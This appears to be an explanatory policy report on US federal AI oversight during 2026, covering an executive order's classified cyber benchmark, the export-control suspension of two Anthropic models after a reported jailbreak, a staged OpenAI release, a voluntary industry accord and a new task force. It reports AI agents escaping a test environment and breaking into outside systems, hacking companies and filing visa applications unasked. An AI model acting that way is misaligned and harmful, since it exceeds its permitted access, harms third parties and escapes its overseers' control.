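Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It begins with the defence of computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs.

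Section 3 deals with the review of new models. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process with four steps:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and sets a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
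3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Fortune (2026) describes them more loosely as coming before "broader release".

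The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. They must consult Kratsios, the Commerce Department (through the head of NIST) and the national cyber director. Trump did not mention CAISI in the order, although it had been testing unreleased models since 2024. He also left Commerce off the list of those the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered.

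Biden's reporting duty had applied to models trained with more than a published amount of computing, and a company could calculate how much it had used. Trump's threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger because a model trained with little computing may still be good at hacking. But the benchmark is secret, so a developer needs the government's help to find out whether its model is covered.

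Trump also specified that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, and elsewhere in the order Trump expressly preserved agencies' existing legal authority. That authority included the Commerce Department's control over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later.

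### The shelved May draft

Trump had nearly signed a similar order in late May. The White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office when it called off the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had pressed Trump overnight to drop the order. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

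The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, while the final order allows up to 30. Lennett found the two texts otherwise very similar, and both ruled out mandatory licensing. The shorter period was probably a concession to the critics, since Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that would have to wait for the review. But Lennett does not report that any of the three critics asked for 30 days.

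A month is enough for a basic assessment. CAISI took 22 days to assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which its developer released on 16 June. But a month leaves little time if testers find a serious weakness, because the developer then has to fix it and the testers have to test the model again. Ninety days would have allowed more than one round of fixes and retesting.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and thought officials could use such open-ended orders to gain control over other parts of AI development, including content. The two criticisms are compatible, because an order can impose no duty on developers and still give officials a way to pressure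 them.

### The national-security memorandum

In the same week, the White House published National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on military and intelligence uses of AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its main policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a Biden-era directive that the roundup describes as centred on safeguards for civil rights and privacy.

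That directive was probably Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made AISI the developers' main contact for testing. If so, AISI's successor, CAISI, lost the presidential instruction for its work, though it was still supposed to evaluate models under Lutnick's mission statement and the action plan. Hindustan Times reported that the new memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. Together, the order and the new memorandum moved formal responsibility for cyber risks from a civilian agency towards the security agencies. The loss of civil rights and privacy safeguards also fits the view that federal policy narrowed.

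### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the government forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and this directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

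According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

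If those tests are right, attackers could have found elsewhere most of what the suspension kept from them. But officials could reasonably worry that a technique that worked on a minor task might also work on a more dangerous one, especially since Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with more safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave another reason for the suspension, Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

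Before the launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

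The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Bloomberg report on the letter relayed by Fortune (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

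Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is notable because Trump's order four weeks earlier had ruled out preclearance. Lutnick did not contradict the order, since his department had acted under export law, but for two and a half weeks Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell Fable 5.

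A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also played a part in the limited release of GPT-5.6, through a request rather than a legal order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed officials the models' capabilities before the 26 June launch. "At their request", it released the models first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

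The request came from the national cyber director's office and Kratsios's office, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

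OpenAI's results support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not complete a full attack on its own. The government therefore wanted more caution than OpenAI's risk rating alone required, although OpenAI also cited the limits of such tests as a reason for a phased release.

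Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies involved, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer.

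Fortune noted that OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI could have legally refused the request and launched more widely. It had also been discussing the model with officials before the action against Anthropic. Still, the request became public less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its newest models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

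### A finished framework that nobody can read

Officials spent July on the rest of the order. On 14 July the White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, 12 days after Trump's deadline for forming it. By 27 July, it had sent the frontier laboratories a draft of the voluntary framework for comment. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also relays a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

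Two days after the 1 August deadline, an official said the White House had met it. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret.

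OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian news report based on Axios. The official told Axios that the administration was working with many more companies than these three. Only developers and researchers who needed the criteria would receive them. He added that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, which suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified.

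Companies that commented on the draft did not necessarily join the framework, and the White House has published no list of participants. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still confidential and that companies did not have to disclose whether they took part. There is no sign that the White House released the framework later in the autumn. OpenAI is the clearest case of participation, because Altman said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra. In June, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered its own staff and computing power for the tests. These promises make its participation likely but do not confirm it.

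Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions private, but those reasons do not apply to the names of participating companies, the timetable or the rules for choosing trusted partners. According to tportal, the companies themselves wanted more clarity so they would know in time whether a future model would be covered.

### CAISI's reports after June

The week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order.

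Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, according to the version in Hindustan Times. They thought Trump had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's powers. Sacks objected that overzealous testing could slow the technology no matter who ran the tests. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, denied any division and said the whole administration was "working closely together".

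CAISI published two more assessments in July. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. About a week later, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Both assessments appeared before the framework was due. The halt therefore either had exceptions or ended within about six weeks.

The more likely explanation is that officials began to allow some reports, perhaps because describing Chinese models' abilities and faults suited the administration's aims. The White House may instead have wanted to stop only reports on American models, but such a halt would have changed little, because CAISI's three previous reports in its public series had also been about Chinese models. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This is consistent with the July reports if CAISI published no assessments after the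 one on Kimi K3, and no later one is known.

Because of this silence, the public has only Anthropic's word for what CAISI found in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that good, its opinion counted against its own department's decision to restrict the model. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the technical reports they published with GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models, credited UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found any that the companies did not mention.

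### Questions from Congress

Senator Budd had raised the halt in his letter of 26 June, and the Associated Press reported further questions from Congress in August. Senate Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked about the wider policy on 3 August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an explanation within 30 days of how the administration limits access to advanced models. They asked for the explanation to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

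The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would help China. A foreign company that fears losing access to an American model overnight may choose a Chinese open-weight one, which nobody can switch off. This commercial argument also matters for safety. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 readily helped with exploit development, so a customer who switched for reliability could end up with weaker safeguards.

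They also wanted Congress to put the review of frontier models into law. Warner had introduced a bill on 21 July that would create a framework for testing these models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems.

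### More review, mostly of one risk

By August 2026 the federal government had four ways to examine or restrict a frontier model, counting the reporting duty that Trump had revoked.

| | Biden's reporting duty | CAISI's agreements | June 2026 framework | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on the developer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What brought a model under it | Computing used in training | The developer's consent | Result on a classified benchmark, if the developer takes part | A reported jailbreak |
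| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber |
| What the government gained | Reports and test results | Access to models | Access for up to 30 days; a say in choosing partners | Suspension of two models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | Yes, in effect |
| Status in August 2026 | Revoked | In force, on the available evidence | Finished but unpublished | Lifted; Commerce could reconsider |

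Trump's officials made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch. Lau and colleagues judged that the order, though voluntary, went further than any previous federal intervention in the AI industry. These interventions are hard to reconcile with the view that Washington abandoned AI safety. The administration still preferred to talk about security rather than safety, although its fact sheet promised rapid deployment of the "best and safest" technology.

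However, almost all of the new activity concerned hacking. The order does not provide for a benchmark on biological weapons or on models that act against their operators. CAISI's testing agreements still cover biological and chemical risks, but these risks received no comparable new process.

Two incidents in July showed the limits of a cyber benchmark. An OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face's. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. A benchmark of hacking ability could have shown that these models were capable of such attacks, but not whether they would carry them out without being asked. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as assessments of offensive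 capability. The government's 30 days also come shortly before a release, and at least one of the models in the OpenAI incident was still an internal prototype.

The framework also does not assure developers that they can keep selling a model after the review. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before the launch but had to withdraw the model three days after the launch. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" them.

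## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report relayed by MeriTalk (2026).

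Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned about loss of control and called on developers to pace their work on new models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An Anthropic engineer also resigned, warning of the dangers of AI, and the Associated Press wrote that Trump then made "a series of policy changes". The sequence alone does not prove that the incidents or the warnings influenced Trump. But the accord he signed on 29 September commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what had happened that summer.

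### The four layers

The accord is one page long. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, was not among the six companies. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the text at length, each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

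1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
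4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry out the steps even if no law required it.

The accord covers more than the June framework. It applies from training, when a prototype can already cause harm, whereas the framework gives the government access shortly before a release. It also covers biological and chemical risks, and models' behavior as well as their capabilities. The language changed too. Nineteen months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, the signatories, including Trump, wrote about developing technology "safely" and "a safe future for everyone".

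The audits are the weakest part of the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor who checks only whether controls work as intended could approve a company whose controls are too weak. The Associated Press reports that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

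None of the four layers gives a task to CAISI or any other federal agency. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies set up internal evaluation systems or hired their own evaluators. Leading developers also made voluntary promises under Biden, but these included sharing model details with AISI and following the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

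### "Morally binding"

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the text. Nearly six weeks later, the Associated Press found that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

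Trump also denied that AI posed much danger. Hindustan Times reported that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for the concerns that Amodei and others had raised. After the meeting with the executives, he reiterated his support for rapidly expanding data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Three of the industry's most prominent figures had wanted to slow down, but none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may build its next model.

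A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to punish a company for breaking its promise, so his remarks make the accord less credible. His officials still made specific demands of the companies later in the autumn.

According to Business Standard, the order Trump signed the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage and gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of the new term. The definition could matter more than the name, because if Congress or an agency later imposes a duty on "super intelligence" companies, it will help decide which companies are covered.

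### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after his meeting with the AI executives, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

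The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. He said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology.

The charter, as news organisations described it, gives much more attention to risk than Trump's announcement did. Hindustan Times lists finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply among the charter's subjects. The Force must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Civil liberties are a small exception, as federal policy has otherwise narrowed towards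 national security. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day deadline for its report. The report is therefore due by about 12 February 2027. No interim findings are known.

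At that meeting the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could bring loss of control back into federal policy at a high level, after the June order left it out. According to Asianet Newsable, the council's leader is Sacks, who had pressed Trump to drop the May draft of that order. Clayton told CNBC that the study would draw on experts, including Nobel laureates, but readers will have reason to check whether its conclusions on control reflect the experts' evidence or Sacks's earlier opinions.

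The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Stan also describes two of the working groups. In one, Clayton and Cairncross will handle the accord. In the other, Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

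Michael is an awkward choice for a system that depends on developers' candour. He wrote the memo justifying the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and a developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure may wonder how he would use the information. But the Pentagon has the technical staff and secure communications to act quickly on a serious warning.

### Who is responsible for an agent

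The visa applications were the Force's first case. Stan reported that its leaders warned AI companies that week that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

On 17 October he argued more broadly, on Lara Trump's television programme, that AI companies cannot escape blame by saying that an agent acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack government or private websites. MeriTalk reported that Clayton used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. His explanation is the clearest evidence that the summer's incidents affected federal policy, because he is the official in charge and he linked a particular incident to a particular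 proposal.

Clayton's remarks were also a considerable change from what Vance said in Paris about the danger from hostile users. Clayton was talking about harm from an American company's product during the company's own tests, with no criminal or foreign government involved.

His statement, made in a television interview, did not change the law, however. He said Americans wanted to know that the government was "requiring" AI companies to address harms, but the requirement he meant was still a proposal. Existing law may fit these cases badly. Federal hacking law mainly targets people who intentionally break into computers, and a prosecutor would struggle to show intent if nobody at the company told the agent to break in. A victim could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers. A statute could settle both questions.

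A reporting duty would also differ from the one Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's version was meant to alert officials to a dangerous model before anything went wrong. The possible duty described in the charter would require companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards after they happened. Those reports would be useful for warning other potential victims but would reveal less about a model that had not yet caused trouble.

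California's SB 53 already imposes a similar duty. If the federal government preempted it before creating its own, companies would have fewer obligations than they have now.

### Investigations under existing law

The FTC has opened an inquiry that may carry more legal weight than the accord. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. A new investigation of the industry is a notable departure from the 2025 action plan, which called for a review of the commission's Biden-era cases in case they burdened innovation.

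Congress has given the commission power to demand documents and to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, and it could try the same argument against a company that signed the accord and then failed to hire an auditor. This would give the promises some indirect legal force, but it would also require the commission to confront companies whose cooperation Ferguson wants in his role as a vice chair of the Force.

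The Justice Department formed its own task force through a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes six aims, including coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities, and writing guidance on how prosecutors should treat unlawful conduct involving AI and judge companies' compliance measures. The department's main targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. The focus is mostly on misuse, but the compliance guidance could also affect how developers supervise their AI agents.

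The same group is to take over the work of the AI task force that the attorney general announced in January 2026, which appears to be the unit Trump created to challenge state AI laws. The group may therefore prosecute harmful uses of AI while also suing states that try to prevent them. It must also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Lawyers at Bracewell thought it was too early to judge the group's impact.

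### A channel to Beijing

The United States also announced a dialogue on AI with China on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. According to Axios, the dialogue included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's statement used "AI". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

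An incident channel partly answers IAPS's complaint that the action plan downplayed the danger that AI outside human control poses to both the United States and China. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But American officials could explain only the incidents they knew about, and for now they depend heavily on companies choosing to tell them.

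The dialogue has a precedent in May 2024, when Biden's officials discussed AI risks with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva. The Trump administration also still emphasizes competition. Clayton told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories, with Musk's SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. They set the first deadlines under the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

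Semafor's reporters thought the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise. If a company has no auditor in January, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. The four layers also now have a federal working group, which is more supervision than the accord's text provided.

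But the deadlines do not fix the central weakness. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin work without knowing which standards the company must meet. The board committees will judge compliance themselves, and the White House announced no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

The White House said officials and companies at the meeting had also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, which protects most private communication and banking, did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The meetings can therefore be used to exchange information about new dangers as well as to check on promises.

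### What binds a developer now

The table separates the duties in force on 4 December 2026 from those that companies had promised or officials were still considering.

| Measure | Legal duty on AI developers | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Auditors and internal teams by 31 December; minimum standards and board reviews by 31 January |
| Incident reporting to the Force | None | An early-warning system; possibly a legal duty |
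| Risk study | None | Advice on cyber, biological and control risks |
| FTC inquiry | Existing consumer protection law | Unknown |
| Justice Department task force | Existing criminal and civil law | Guidance on prosecutions and compliance |
| Dialogue with China | None | Further exchanges on incidents |

None of these measures created a new federal duty for developers. Officials could still use older powers, including the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But a company that trained a dangerous model, told nobody and refused to hire an auditor would not have broken any rule from the accord or the Force.

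The autumn's measures partly reversed the retreat. Federal officials again treated a model's own behaviour as a danger, and the White House asked companies to manage biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. But the federal government was only considering a new binding requirement almost two years after Trump had revoked an earlier one.

### The critics, the reply and the new Congress

Democrats in Congress objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity. Trahan's point is hard to dispute, because a president can dissolve the Force as easily as Trump created it. Gottheimer's question should be easier to answer in February, when the Force is due to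 say whether it recommends a reporting law.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also argued that letting laboratories police their own models, without a clear role for government testing, weakens independent checks. He said decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

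Ferguson's consumer protection role and the charter's reference to civil liberties somewhat weaken Toh's first criticism. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the White House was keeping its June framework confidential, and the accord's auditors would report to company boards.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It replied that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned the risk study, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". Clayton has offered a fuller defence, saying he wants candid talks between government and industry that keep officials informed at each step without holding companies back. He has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve.

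That comparison supports the critics' case as much as Clayton's. The accord's layers of internal checks, outside audit and board oversight resemble the controls on a large American company's finances. But federal law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, auditors follow common standards, and investors can read the results. Voluntary promises may be a sensible way to start, since companies can adopt them within months and officials can learn which controls work before writing a law. To provide comparable assurance, though, they would need legally required audits, common standards and public results.

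The November midterms made such a law somewhat more likely. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so they can call hearings and summon witnesses as the accord's first deadlines pass. Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. Trump could veto it, but he would have to explain why the law should not require companies to do what they promised him in September.
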